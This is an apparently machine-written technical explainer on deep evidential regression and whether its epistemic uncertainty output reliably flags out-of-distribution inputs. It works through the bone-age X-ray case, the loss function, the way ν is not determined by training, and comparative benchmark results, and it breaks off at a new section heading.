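# Epistemic uncertainty from evidential regression as a detector of out-of-distribution inputs

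## What an evidential regression network reports

A regression network is a neural network that predicts a number, such as a child's age from an X-ray or the distance to a wall from a photograph. It outputs a number for any input of the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data. Evidential regression trains the network to output two estimates of uncertainty along with each prediction, one for noise in the data and one for the model's lack of knowledge. If the estimate for lack of knowledge rises on unfamiliar inputs, a user can set those predictions aside.

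In *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?*, Yi, Arun and colleagues (2021) tested a radiology network that gives no such warning. The network runs in a public web application that estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray of the left hand. It was trained on 12,612 hand X-rays and won a 2017 competition of the Radiological Society of North America, with a mean error of about 4.3 months. The team uploaded 50 hand X-rays and 50 images from each of seven other categories: elbow X-rays, adult chest X-rays, street numbers, faces, flowers, cars and houses. The application returned a bone age for all 350 images that were not hand X-rays. On a further set of chest X-rays from children between one and five years old, the mean predicted age was 11.2 years, and 49 of the 50 predictions were above five. An age of 11.2 years is an ordinary output for this application, so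 the number alone gives a doctor no reason to doubt it.

### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty due to noise in the data, which more data would not remove. Two radiologists may read the same X-ray a few months apart, and a million more X-rays would not make them agree. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, connect the two through a standard identity, the law of total variance. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and suppose that the training data leave several settings plausible. The variance of a future target y at some input is then

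Var(y) = E_θ[Var(y | θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | θ]).

The aleatoric part is the average E_θ[Var(y | θ)], the noise that would remain if we knew the right model. The epistemic part is the spread Var_θ(E[y | θ]), which measures how far the plausible models differ in their mean predictions. With enough data, only one model stays plausible and the spread goes to zero, at least if the model class includes the true relationship.

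For most practical problems, whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric (noise) or epistemic depends on the inputs and the class of models being used. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random for a model that doesn't include the die's motion but predictable in principle for one that does.

Many networks learn to output a variance as well as a mean. *HERE* (2026), which describes a system that chooses camera viewpoints for mapping a scene, points out that a high variance alone cannot distinguish noisy data from an uncertain model. The difference matters there because a new viewpoint can reduce the model's uncertainty but not the noise in the data. In the bone-age application, a blurred hand X-ray and a photograph of a tulip might both deserve a wide error bar, the X-ray because the image is poor and the tulip because it is unlike the training data.

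### Unfamiliar inputs, and two ways to score an uncertainty estimate

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training inputs. The tulip is OOD for a bone-age network. An atypical input comes from the training distribution, but from a region with few training examples, such as an X-ray of the hand of a child with a rare growth disorder, taken at one of the hospitals that supplied the training set. *Beyond Confidence* (2023), a paper on classifiers, distinguishes atypical inputs from ambiguous ones. It measures atypicality by the density of the data around an input, or by distance. An ambiguous input can be entirely typical, with thousands of similar training examples whose labels disagree. In this report's terms, ambiguous inputs should get high aleatoric uncertainty and atypical inputs should get high epistemic uncertainty.

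Researchers judge uncertainty estimates mostly by calibration and by AUROC, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call a regression model calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the target about 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Their calibration error is the sum, over several levels p, of the squared difference between p and the fraction of test targets that fall below the predicted p-quantile. They point out that a forecaster that ignores its input and always returns the overall distribution of the targets is calibrated, so they also ask for sharpness, meaning intervals as tight as possible.

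Calibration also depends on the population of inputs and can fail when that population changes. Haußmann and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional problem with training data from a limited interval. They compared a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions), a Bayesian neural network, an ensemble whose members repel one another during training, and a network with conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out data. All four methods came close to their nominal coverage inside the training interval, but their coverage was clearly off when the test set included points outside it. The study did not include an evidential network in this comparison.

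AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random OOD input above a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two OOD inputs receive uncertainties of 3 and 5, and two in-distribution inputs receive 1 and 4. The OOD input has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to be lower for OOD inputs. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every uncertainty by a thousand doesn't change it, even if the uncertainties are then no longer calibrated.

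### How ensembles and dropout estimate ignorance

A deep ensemble is several networks trained from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five. Each network trains on the whole dataset, in its own random order, and outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The ensemble's prediction is the average of the means, μ\*, and its variance is the average of σₘ² + μₘ², minus μ\*². This equals the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means, which match the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the law of total variance. Training makes the networks' predictions similar where data are plentiful, but differences from their random starts can persist where there are none. Haußmann and colleagues warn that the networks can still collapse onto similar functions,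 which makes the spread of their predictions too small. The bone-age application also ran an ensemble, but it returned only a predicted age, so users could not see any disagreement between its networks.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of the network at each step, originally to prevent overfitting. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) leave it on at prediction time, pass the same input through the network T times, and use the variance of the T outputs plus a constant for the noise as the model's uncertainty. They derive the procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process. They demonstrate it on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the end of the training data, an ordinary dropout network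 predicted a senseless value with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout the prediction was still senseless, but it had a wide band of uncertainty around it. An uncertainty estimate can do little more than this on an OOD input, since it does not correct the prediction.

### The four outputs of the evidential head

Both methods have to evaluate a network several times for each prediction. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019; presented at NeurIPS 2020) describes a method intended to get the same two uncertainties from one evaluation. The method changes only the network's final layer, the evidential head.

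Evidential regression starts from the common assumption that the target y is drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². A conventional network based on this assumption outputs one value for μ and one for σ², and training adjusts both to maximize the probability of the observed targets. The fitted σ² measures the noise in the targets, but not how precisely the data determine μ.

Amini and colleagues therefore treat μ and σ² themselves as unknown, and have the network output a probability distribution over the pair. They use the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which has two layers:

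σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν)

The inverse-gamma is a distribution over positive numbers, here the possible noise levels. Given a noise level, the possible means follow a bell curve centred on γ, which is narrower when ν is larger. Each draw from this two-layer distribution gives a mean and a noise level, which define one candidate Gaussian for the target, so the head describes a distribution over Gaussians.

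The reason for choosing this distribution is that it is conjugate to the Gaussian. If a normal-inverse-gamma describes someone's beliefs about μ and σ² before they see some measurements, then another normal-inverse-gamma describes them afterwards, and simple arithmetic leads from one to the other. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a paper on reconstructing images from CT scans, prints the rule for the centre. Starting from γ₀ and ν₀, and after n measurements with average ȳ,

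γ = (ν₀γ₀ + nȳ) / (ν₀ + n).

The old centre γ₀ enters this weighted average exactly as if it were the mean of ν₀ earlier measurements. This is why ν is usually described as a count of virtual observations, meaning imagined measurements that support the predicted mean. Likewise, α counts virtual observations that support the variance.

In the evidential head, ν is a count only by analogy. The network computes ν from the input with its learned weights, just as it computes γ, and never counts the training examples near that input. *ELECTRIC* therefore treats its head's outputs as operational quantities, whose usefulness users must check through calibration, the correlation between uncertainty and error, and performance on the task itself.

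In code the head is four output units for each target. The value of γ may be any real number, so its unit is linear. The other three must be positive, and each passes through the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), which turns any number z into a positive one. For α the implementation adds 1 to the result, because the formula for the expected noise requires α > 1. Three quantities then follow:

- prediction: E[μ] = γ
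- aleatoric uncertainty: E[σ²] = β/(α − 1)
- epistemic uncertainty: Var[μ] = β/(ν(α − 1))

The aleatoric formula is the mean of the inverse-gamma distribution. The epistemic formula is the variance of μ, which is σ²/ν at a given noise level. Averaging over noise levels replaces σ² with β/(α − 1).

As an invented example, a network that predicts age in months from a hand X-ray might return γ = 120, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 72. The predicted age is 120 months. The aleatoric uncertainty is 72/(3 − 1) = 36, a standard deviation of 6 months. The epistemic uncertainty is 36/4 = 9, a standard deviation of 3 months. If only ν changed, the epistemic standard deviation would be 0.6 months at ν = 100 and 12 months at ν = 0.25, while the aleatoric standard deviation would stay at 6 months.

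The epistemic value is the aleatoric value divided by ν, so it can rise on a strange input either because ν falls or because the network's noise estimate rises while ν stays the same. A user who looks only at the epistemic value, β/(ν(α − 1)), cannot tell which happened. Amini and colleagues use this expression for the epistemic part alone, but *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026) uses it for the total predictive variance.

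### The training loss

Training has to fit four outputs, and the dataset supplies one number per example, the target y. The values of μ and σ² behind that target are never observed. Amini and colleagues get around this by averaging over them. They take the probability of y under every candidate Gaussian, weight it by the probability that the head assigns to that candidate, and integrate. For the normal-inverse-gamma the integral has an exact solution, a Student-t distribution, which looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails. It has its centre at γ and 2α degrees of freedom (the fewer, the heavier the tails), and its squared scale is

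w² = β(1 + ν)/(να).

This w is the predictive width. In the example above, w² = 72 × 5/(4 × 3) = 30, so w is about 5.5 months. The Student-t distribution has six degrees of freedom, so its variance is 1.5 times w², or 45. This is the sum of the aleatoric variance, 36, and the epistemic variance, 9, as the law of total variance requires.

The main term of the loss is the negative logarithm of the Student-t density at the observed target. With Ω = 2β(1 + ν), it reads

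L_NLL = ½ log(π/ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log(ν(y − γ)² + Ω) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½)),

where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. The formula looks forbidding, but what it rewards is easy to state: high predicted density at the place where the target actually fell. A prediction γ close to y lowers the loss. So does a width that matches the typical size of the errors, because a curve that is too wide spreads its density thinly and one that is too narrow leaves the target out in its tail. In the example, a target 6 months from the prediction costs 3.30 and a target 24 months away costs 7.68. What this term scores is the single curve over y, and different settings of the four outputs can produce the same curve, a degeneracy that *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) also notes.

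Amini and colleagues add a second term, the evidence regulariser:

L_R = |y − γ| (2ν + α).

"Deep Evidential Regression" calls 2ν + α the total evidence and describes it as the sum of the virtual observations, although the sum of the two counts would be ν + α. The regularization term in the loss is this evidence multiplied by the absolute error. It is zero for an exact prediction, however large ν and α are, and large for a bad prediction with a lot of evidence. Each extra unit of ν adds twice the absolute error to the term, so wherever the network keeps making errors, training pushes ν and α down and the epistemic uncertainty up.

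This error-based regulariser is a substitute for a more principled penalty. Earlier evidential classifiers use a penalty that pulls misleading evidence towards zero, and they measure the distance to zero evidence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This divergence is undefined at zero evidence for the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. Amini and colleagues tried pulling towards a tiny amount of evidence, ε, instead, but the results were so sensitive to ε that no penalty strength had the desired effect. In their published reply to reviewers, they also accepted a reviewer's description of the error-based regulariser as detecting evidence that leads to the wrong target, rather than a lack of evidence.

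The total loss for one example is L_NLL + λL_R, where the user chooses λ. Amini and colleagues report that uncertainty estimates are overconfident when λ = 0 and inflated when λ is too large. They used 0.01 for a small synthetic problem and 0.1 for images. The manuscript-dating paper also uses 0.1 and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. There is no reason to expect one value to suit every dataset. In the running example with λ = 0.01, the regulariser adds 0.66 to the loss for the 6-month error and 2.64 for the 24-month error. If the ages were in years, these additions would be twelve times smaller, while L_NLL would change by the same constant for every prediction. Rescaling the targets to a standard deviation of one, as Amini and colleagues did for their benchmarks, removes this dependence on units, but λ still has to be tuned.

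For OOD detection, the most important fact about this loss is that training evaluates it only on the training examples. Both terms contain y, so they can be computed only for inputs with a known target. The photograph of a tulip has no bone age and never enters the calculation. When the network does receive one, ν, α and β take whatever values the weights produce, and those weights were optimised only on images of hands. No term in the loss makes ν small for a tulip. Amini and colleagues conceded this in their reply to reviewers, writing that the method "provides no guarantees" of high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and rested their case on experiments.

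Ensembles and dropout also train only on inputs with known targets, and they come with no guarantee either. But an ensemble makes five predictions for the tulip and measures how far apart they are, so its estimate describes predictions at that input. The evidential head outputs its estimate directly, through the same kind of extrapolation that produces the predicted age. If we can't trust the predicted age of a tulip, we need a further argument for trusting the accompanying ν more.

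### Why people use it anyway

Evidential regression is attractive mostly for practical reasons. It uses one network, trained once and evaluated once per prediction, and adding it to existing code requires only three extra output units and a new loss. It also needs no OOD examples for training. Some earlier methods for classification, such as Prior Networks, train the model to be uncertain on a second dataset of OOD inputs, and for most applications it is hard to decide what that dataset should contain. For example, the developer of a bone-age model might include images of tulips and cars but omit X-rays of elbows.

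Amini and colleagues measured the speed on nine small benchmark datasets, covering subjects such as Boston house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. They gave both competing methods five samples and ran them in parallel, which favours those methods.

| Method | Networks to train | Evaluations per prediction | Origin of the epistemic estimate | Time per prediction (range over nine datasets) |
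|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential head | 1 | 1 | the formula β/(ν(α − 1)) | 0.84–1.18 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 5 | spread over random dropout masks | 2.93–3.45 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | spread over networks | 3.32–3.80 ms |

The evidential network averages about 0.9 milliseconds, dropout 3.1 and ensembles 3.5. The accompanying text describes dropout as slightly slower than ensembles, but the measurements show it was faster on all nine datasets. The evidential network's advantage should be larger without parallel hardware, since the five evaluations would run one after another. Saving two or three milliseconds matters little to a radiologist, but it is more useful for a robot that processes every frame of a video. Amini and colleagues single out robotics as an application.

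The same benchmarks are less one-sided on accuracy. The evidential network had the lowest negative log-likelihood on seven of the nine datasets and was within the margin of error on the other two. Dropout had the lower root-mean-square error on six of the nine, in some cases clearly, with 5.23 against 5.85 for concrete strength and 1.66 against 2.06 for the energy use of buildings. All of these figures come from random splits of each dataset into training and test sets, so the test inputs belong to the training distribution. Good scores on them are therefore no evidence of how the network treats an out-of-distribution input such as the tulip.

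The method has spread well beyond its first benchmarks. *ELECTRIC* describes the direct four-output form as widely adopted, and Haußmann and colleagues list applications in particle physics that include identifying jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. *ELECTRIC* itself uses the epistemic value to set how strongly a learned image model influences a CT reconstruction, so a value wrongly close to zero would give the learned model too much weight.

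## Ignorance, unfamiliar inputs and large errors are different things

A doctor who sees high epistemic uncertainty beside a predicted bone age could read it in several ways. The image may come from a source unlike the training X-rays, the network may predict this age less accurately than a better-informed model would, or the predicted age may be far from the true one. People often use one score for all three, but an input can be high on one and low on the others.

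### Regret and error

Whether an input is OOD depends only on where the inputs come from, not on the target or the network. The other two quantities need a definition of the best possible prediction. For squared error, this is the true mean of the target at that input, h(x), which a predictor with full knowledge of the data source would output. Franc and Paplhám (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, call the gap in performance between a learned predictor and this ideal one the regret. If the network predicts γ, its expected squared error splits into two parts:

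E[(y − γ)²] = Var(y | x) + (γ − h(x))².

The variance of the label y for a given input is noise, which even the ideal predictor cannot avoid. The squared distance between the model's prediction γ and the ideal prediction is the regret. The actual error on one X-ray, y − γ, also depends on the noise in that single measurement, so a radiologist's odd reading can make a good prediction look bad or happen to match a bad one.

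Some invented X-rays show how these quantities come apart. Ages are in months, and the last three columns are in squared months.

| X-ray | OOD? | Best prediction | Network's prediction | Noise variance | Regret | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image from a new type of scanner; extrapolation works | yes | 120 | 120 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Clear image from a new type of scanner; extrapolation fails | yes | 120 | 150 | 36 | 900 | 936 |
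| Blurred image from a training hospital | no | 120 | 120 | 576 | 0 | 576 |
| Clear image of a rare growth disorder, from a training hospital | no | 90 | 110 | 25 | 400 | 425 |

An OOD alarm should flag both scanner images, including the one the network reads perfectly. A regret alarm should flag the failed extrapolation and the growth disorder. The blurred image should trigger neither alarm, although its typical error is 24 months.

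A tulip has no bone age, so h(x) does not exist for the photograph of a tulip, and neither regret nor error has a value. The only meaningful question is where the image came from. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) note in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that the true relation between inputs and targets is defined only where the data source can produce inputs.

In theory, the evidential head's epistemic value estimates regret. The value is the variance of μ, which would equal the expected squared distance between the prediction γ and the true mean if μ really had the distribution that the head outputs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this equality is exact for a Bayesian predictor under squared loss. Using the value to detect OOD inputs also assumes that regret is high on unfamiliar inputs and low on familiar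 ones.

### The best score for each purpose

Paplhám and colleagues ask which score would solve each task if everything about the data were known. For OOD detection, let p_id(x) be the density of in-distribution inputs and p_ood(x) the density of the inputs to detect. The best score is the likelihood ratio

p_ood(x) / p_id(x).

This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests. At any false-alarm rate, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio catches at least as many OOD inputs as using any other score, because these inputs give the most detections per false alarm. The ratio does not involve the target y, the loss or the network's predictions.

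The ratio depends on p_ood, so the best detector for elbow X-rays differs from the best detector for flowers. Low density under the training distribution is also not enough to identify OOD inputs. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang, 2022) lists the belief that OOD data should have lower density as one of these falsehoods. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren et al., 2019), the familiar inputs were small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the OOD inputs were pictures of house numbers. Density alone had an AUROC of 0.095, so it nearly always ranked the house numbers as more typical than the photographs. A likelihood ratio between two models raised the AUROC to 0.931.

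For finding regret, the best score is the regret itself. Selective prediction, in which a model may abstain on some inputs and should make small errors on the rest, calls for the total expected error, noise included. Paplhám and colleagues also solve the cases in between, where a user limits both the average error and the average regret of the accepted inputs and wants to accept as many as possible. With A for the noise and E for the regret, the best rule rejects an input when

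(1 − λ)A + λE > τ, with λ between ½ and 1.

The limits determine λ and the threshold τ. Both limits are on averages, so the rule can be applied to each input separately. Accepting an input adds one prediction and uses up part of each limit. Regret counts towards both limits and noise towards only one, so the weight on regret is never smaller than the weight on noise. Selective prediction is the case λ = ½, and it rejects the blurred X-ray before the growth disorder (576 against 425). The order reverses above about λ = 0.58, and at λ = 1 only regret counts.

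An evidential head outputs estimates of A and E, so a user can compute any of these sums. None of its four outputs estimates the likelihood ratio.

### A regression problem where everything is known

Paplhám and colleagues compare the optimal scores on a one-dimensional regression problem with inputs x between 0.01 and 1. The true curve oscillates fast at low x, where there is little noise. The noise variance, 4x⁴ + 0.001, grows with x. Around x = 0.4, the density of training inputs drops to 2% of what it would otherwise be. They drew 50 training points and fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, that could represent the true curve exactly.

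Each optimal score then flags the 20% of inputs where it is highest. The inputs flagged for selective prediction lie in the noisy region, those flagged for regret lie where the fitted curve is wrong, and those flagged for OOD detection, with a uniform p_ood, lie where training data are sparse. The regret and OOD sets have an overlap (intersection divided by union) of at most 0.35, so they share at most about half of their inputs. The selective-prediction and OOD sets have an overlap of at most 0.01.

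The example was constructed so that the best scores for the tasks differ. It proves that this can happen even with a correct model and perfect knowledge, but not that it usually does.

There is some evidence that ignorance and unfamiliar inputs often go together. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) argues that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the inputs, and supports this with one experiment on synthetic images whose density is known. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses a regression task in which each input is a mosaic of four handwritten digits and the target is the four-digit number. Estimates of excess risk, another name for regret, were generally the best scores for telling these mosaics from out-of-distribution images.

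A thought experiment by D'Angelo and Henning shows why this agreement does not always hold. Suppose that only two curves are possible, g and h, which differ everywhere, and that the data come from g on a limited interval. Once the data have ruled out h, epistemic uncertainty is zero at every input, however far from the interval. Zero is the correct estimate of regret, since g extrapolates perfectly, but it is useless as an OOD score because it is the same inside and outside the interval. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that treating high uncertainty as a sign of an OOD input causes errors that larger models, more data and better epistemic estimates do not remove.

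### Fourteen methods on data with repeated labels

Measuring regret on real data requires the true distribution of the target, which cannot be determined from one label per example. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used images labelled by several people and treated the spread of those labels as the true distribution. They compared fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and an evidential network. With synthetic data, researchers can instead build a reference distribution by retraining a model on many fresh datasets.

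Most of these datasets are for classification. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small photographs with about fifty labels each, and the DCIC collection has eight datasets on subjects such as plankton and tree species. The exception is APPA-REAL, which has face photographs with several people's guesses of each person's age. The team scored the age predictions as regression, by absolute or squared error, but the networks output a probability for each whole age from 0 to 100. The evidential method is an earlier classifier that outputs a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, not the four-output head of Amini and colleagues. Its ranks therefore do not transfer directly to evidential regression.

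The team scored each method on regret by accepting inputs in order of increasing epistemic estimate and averaging the regret of the accepted inputs over all acceptance rates. They rescaled this average so that 0 is a perfect order and 1 a random one. They scored selective prediction the same way, using total error instead of regret. The table gives the evidential method's ranks, with the scores in brackets. "Near" OOD sets resemble the training images and "far" ones do not. The two DCIC datasets are the ones on which the evidential method detected OOD inputs best and worst.

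| Dataset | Methods | Near OOD (AUROC) | Far OOD (AUROC) | Regret | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 14 | 5th (0.861) | 6th (0.891) | 1st (0.153) | 1st (0.058) |
| APPA-REAL, absolute error | 14 | 5th (0.644) | 1st (0.886) | 10th (0.719) | 12th (0.757) |
| DCIC, Treeversity#6 | 15 | – | 1st (0.978) | 7th (0.554) | 13th (1.047) |
| DCIC, Plankton | 15 | – | 13th (0.478) | 12th (0.342) | 13th (0.354) |

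The method ranked first for regret on CIFAR-10H under the log loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct class, but 13th under the Brier loss, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. It also had the worst of the fourteen results before rescaling, so it ranked its own errors well but made larger errors than the other methods. Its aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.999, while the true noise and regret correlated at 0.87, so the two estimates together gave a user almost no more information than one.

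The methods' rankings by OOD detection and by regret were nearly unrelated on CIFAR-10H, with correlations of 0.18 for near and 0.04 for far OOD sets. On DCIC, the median correlation was 0.21. The correlations were higher on the age data, the closest of these datasets to regression, at 0.64 for near and 0.47 for far OOD sets. Methods that estimated regret well there also tended to detect OOD faces, but the evidential method was an exception, ranking first on far OOD images and tenth on regret.

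The near OOD images for the age data were drawings, dolls, statues and animals, none of which has an age to estimate. No method scored above 0.675 on them. A simple classifier trained to separate these images from the age data reached 0.983, using the same image features that every method received. Training on OOD examples gave it an advantage, and some of its success came from differences in style between the image sources, since it also scored 0.936 at separating the age data from ordinary faces in the second source. The features still held much more information about unfamiliarity than the age predictors' uncertainty estimates did.

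*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) also found this difference in medical image classifiers. Scores based on a network's internal features were better than confidence-based scores at detecting OOD inputs, but worse at detecting wrong predictions.

### Is a correct ranking enough?

An out-of-distribution alarm compares a score with a threshold, so it works if unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones, whether or not the score equals the regret or any other quantity. A badly calibrated epistemic value can therefore still be a perfect detector.

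But the correct ranking depends on what the alarm is for, and in the X-ray table an OOD alarm and an error alarm need different orders. The engineer also has to fix the threshold in advance, usually without knowing which OOD inputs will turn up. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so two scores with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the chosen threshold. Suppose one score places 90% of OOD inputs above every familiar input and the other 10% below every familiar input. A second score places all OOD inputs above 90% of the familiar inputs but below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. With a threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, the first score misses 10% of the OOD inputs and the second misses all of them.

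Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested ten regression methods on eight image datasets. The test data included satellite images from African countries absent from the training data, and heart scans with larger volumes than those in training. Some of the methods output a 90% interval only when an uncertainty score was below a threshold. All ten were well calibrated without a shift but highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets. Methods that based the score on the density of internal features did relatively well, but many of the intervals they output were still too narrow.

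### What "reliably flags" should mean

For an evidential head to count as a reliable detector of some kind of OOD input, it should do well on all of the following:

- **Ranking.** The AUROC of its epistemic value is high for that kind of input.
- **Misses at a fixed false-alarm rate.** The user sets the threshold on held-out familiar inputs, for instance so that 5% of them raise an alarm, and counts the OOD inputs that fall below it.
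- **Stability.** Both results hold up when the user retrains the network from other random starts and on other splits of the data.

Benchmarks often set the threshold to detect 95% of OOD inputs and report the false alarm rate instead of the miss rate. Choosing that threshold requires OOD examples, which a hospital may not have. Missed inputs are also worth examining separately, because the prediction for an OOD input with a very low uncertainty score looks like one of the network's safest.

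When a paper reports averages, it is easy to overlook how much results vary between runs. In the CIFAR-10H comparison by Paplhám and colleagues, the evidential method's AUROC on far OOD images had a standard deviation of 0.027 over three training runs, the largest of the fourteen methods. The median was 0.008, and the deep ensemble's was 0.001. Thresholds vary as well. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) describes a way to set the threshold for detecting defects in manufactured parts, using 150 normal images and aiming to keep false alarms below 10%. For one detector, the false-alarm rates on new normal images were 4.8%, 5.2% and 12.3% on three random splits of the same data.

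## Does training determine the epistemic value?

Training an evidential network twice on the same data can produce different epistemic values, because networks that fit the targets equally well can divide the same total variance between noise and epistemic uncertainty in any proportion. The training loss gives good reason to expect similar predicted means and total variances both times, but almost no reason to expect similar epistemic values.

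### One fit, many epistemic values

The head has four outputs, but the Student-t curve that L_NLL scores has only three parameters: its centre γ, its 2α degrees of freedom and its predictive width w. Substituting Ω = 2β(1 + ν) = 2ναw² into the formula for L_NLL shows what happens to the fourth. Every ν cancels, and the loss becomes

L_NLL = ½ log π − α log(2αw²) + (α + ½) log((y − γ)² + 2αw²) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½)).

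A network can therefore change ν at no cost, provided that it also changes β so as to keep w the same. Solving w² = β(1 + ν)/(να) for β gives the value that compensates:

β = w²αν/(1 + ν).

With this β, the two uncertainties are

- aleatoric: β/(α − 1) = w²αν/((α − 1)(1 + ν))
- epistemic: β/(ν(α − 1)) = w²α/((α − 1)(1 + ν))

The aleatoric and epistemic variances add up to w²α/(α − 1), the variance of the Student-t distribution. The targets determine this total but not ν, which sets the epistemic share, 1/(1 + ν). Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, describe the path of equally good pairs (ν, β) and conclude that minimising the loss is not enough to find the four outputs.

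With w² = 9 and α = 2, the total variance is 18. The table shows three heads on this path and the loss each would have for a target 3 units from its prediction, with λ = 0.01.

| ν | β | Aleatoric | Epistemic | L_NLL | Regulariser, λL_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 16.36 | 2.64 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.64 | 0.120 |
| 100 | 17.82 | 17.82 | 0.18 | 2.64 | 6.060 |

The epistemic values, expressed as standard deviations, fall from 4.0 for the first head to 0.4 for the last. A user would think the predicted mean very uncertain after seeing the first value and nearly exact after seeing the last. Yet all three heads give the same likelihood for every target.

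More data of the same kind would not help determine the epistemic value. The network computes ν and β separately for each input, so β can still compensate for changes in ν however many examples there are. The three heads cannot be distinguished on test data either, because they have the same predictive density and so the same prediction intervals, calibration and negative log-likelihood. The evidential network's good likelihoods in the benchmarks by Amini and colleagues are therefore evidence about its total variance, but not about its epistemic share. A real network cannot output every conceivable function, so its architecture may favour some values of ν over others, but that preference need not be related to how familiar an input is.

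### Why the regulariser does not repair this

Unlike L_NLL, the evidence regulariser, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), depends on ν. If γ, α and w stay fixed while β compensates, the total loss is linear in ν with slope 2λ|y − γ|. Unless the prediction is exact, this slope is positive, so the loss keeps falling as ν approaches zero. Since ν must be positive, no value minimises the loss.

In this limit β also goes to zero, the aleatoric uncertainty vanishes, and the epistemic uncertainty accounts for all of the variance. In the example, moving from ν = 0.1 to ν = 0.01 raises the epistemic value from 16.36 to 17.82 and lowers the regulariser from 0.066 to 0.061. The same happens at every training input with some error, whether it has thousands of close neighbours or none. Noise alone keeps the error above zero, and a larger error makes the slope steeper without changing its direction. Together, the two terms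 therefore fix a value of ν that would otherwise be free, and this value does not depend on the density of the data.

Meinert and colleagues saw the effect on aleatoric uncertainty in the toy problem that Amini and colleagues had used. They drew 1,000 points from y = x³ between −4 and 4, added noise with a standard deviation of 3, and trained 50 networks. The predictive width came out close to the correct 3, and α settled near 2. But the estimated aleatoric standard deviation formed a hump that reached only about 0.7, although the noise was 3 everywhere. With w = 3 and α = 2, that peak corresponds to ν ≈ 0.03, which means the head attributes about 97% of the variance to epistemic uncertainty in the middle of the training data.

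Changing the weights in the regulariser would not help. Meinert and colleagues think ν + 2α is a better count of evidence than 2ν + α, because α corresponds to 2α virtual measurements of the variance. Their version halves the regulariser's slope in ν but does not change its sign. They argue that a further constraint on β would help.

### What a second measurement would add

If one radiologist reads an X-ray and gives an age well above the network's prediction, the prediction could be too low or the reading could be noisy. A second radiologist's independent reading would help distinguish the two. If both ages are well above the prediction, it is probably too low, but if one is high and the other low, the disagreement looks more like noise.

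The same reasoning applies within the head's own distribution. Two targets measured for the same input share the unknown mean μ but have independent noise, so their covariance is Var[μ], the epistemic value, and their correlation is 1/(1 + ν). The three heads in the table predict correlations of 0.91, 0.50 and 0.01, so a dataset with two targets per input could distinguish them. Ordinary training data have only one target per input, and cannot distinguish the heads because all three predict the same distribution for a single target.

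Several recent methods use the second measurement. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), a paper on regression, trains on triplets of an input and two outcomes, and estimates epistemic uncertainty from a covariance between two model outputs. It reports good results on synthetic data and on measurements from a wind tunnel and an anechoic room. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) does something similar for classification. On its one-dimensional test problem, the estimate matched the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities even where the model fitted badly, while ensembles stayed confident there. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves a guarantee for the split into noise and ignorance, but its method requires several independent labels per input. Crowdsourced datasets often have these, but for most regression problems someone would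 have to measure the same inputs again.

### Would a different loss help?

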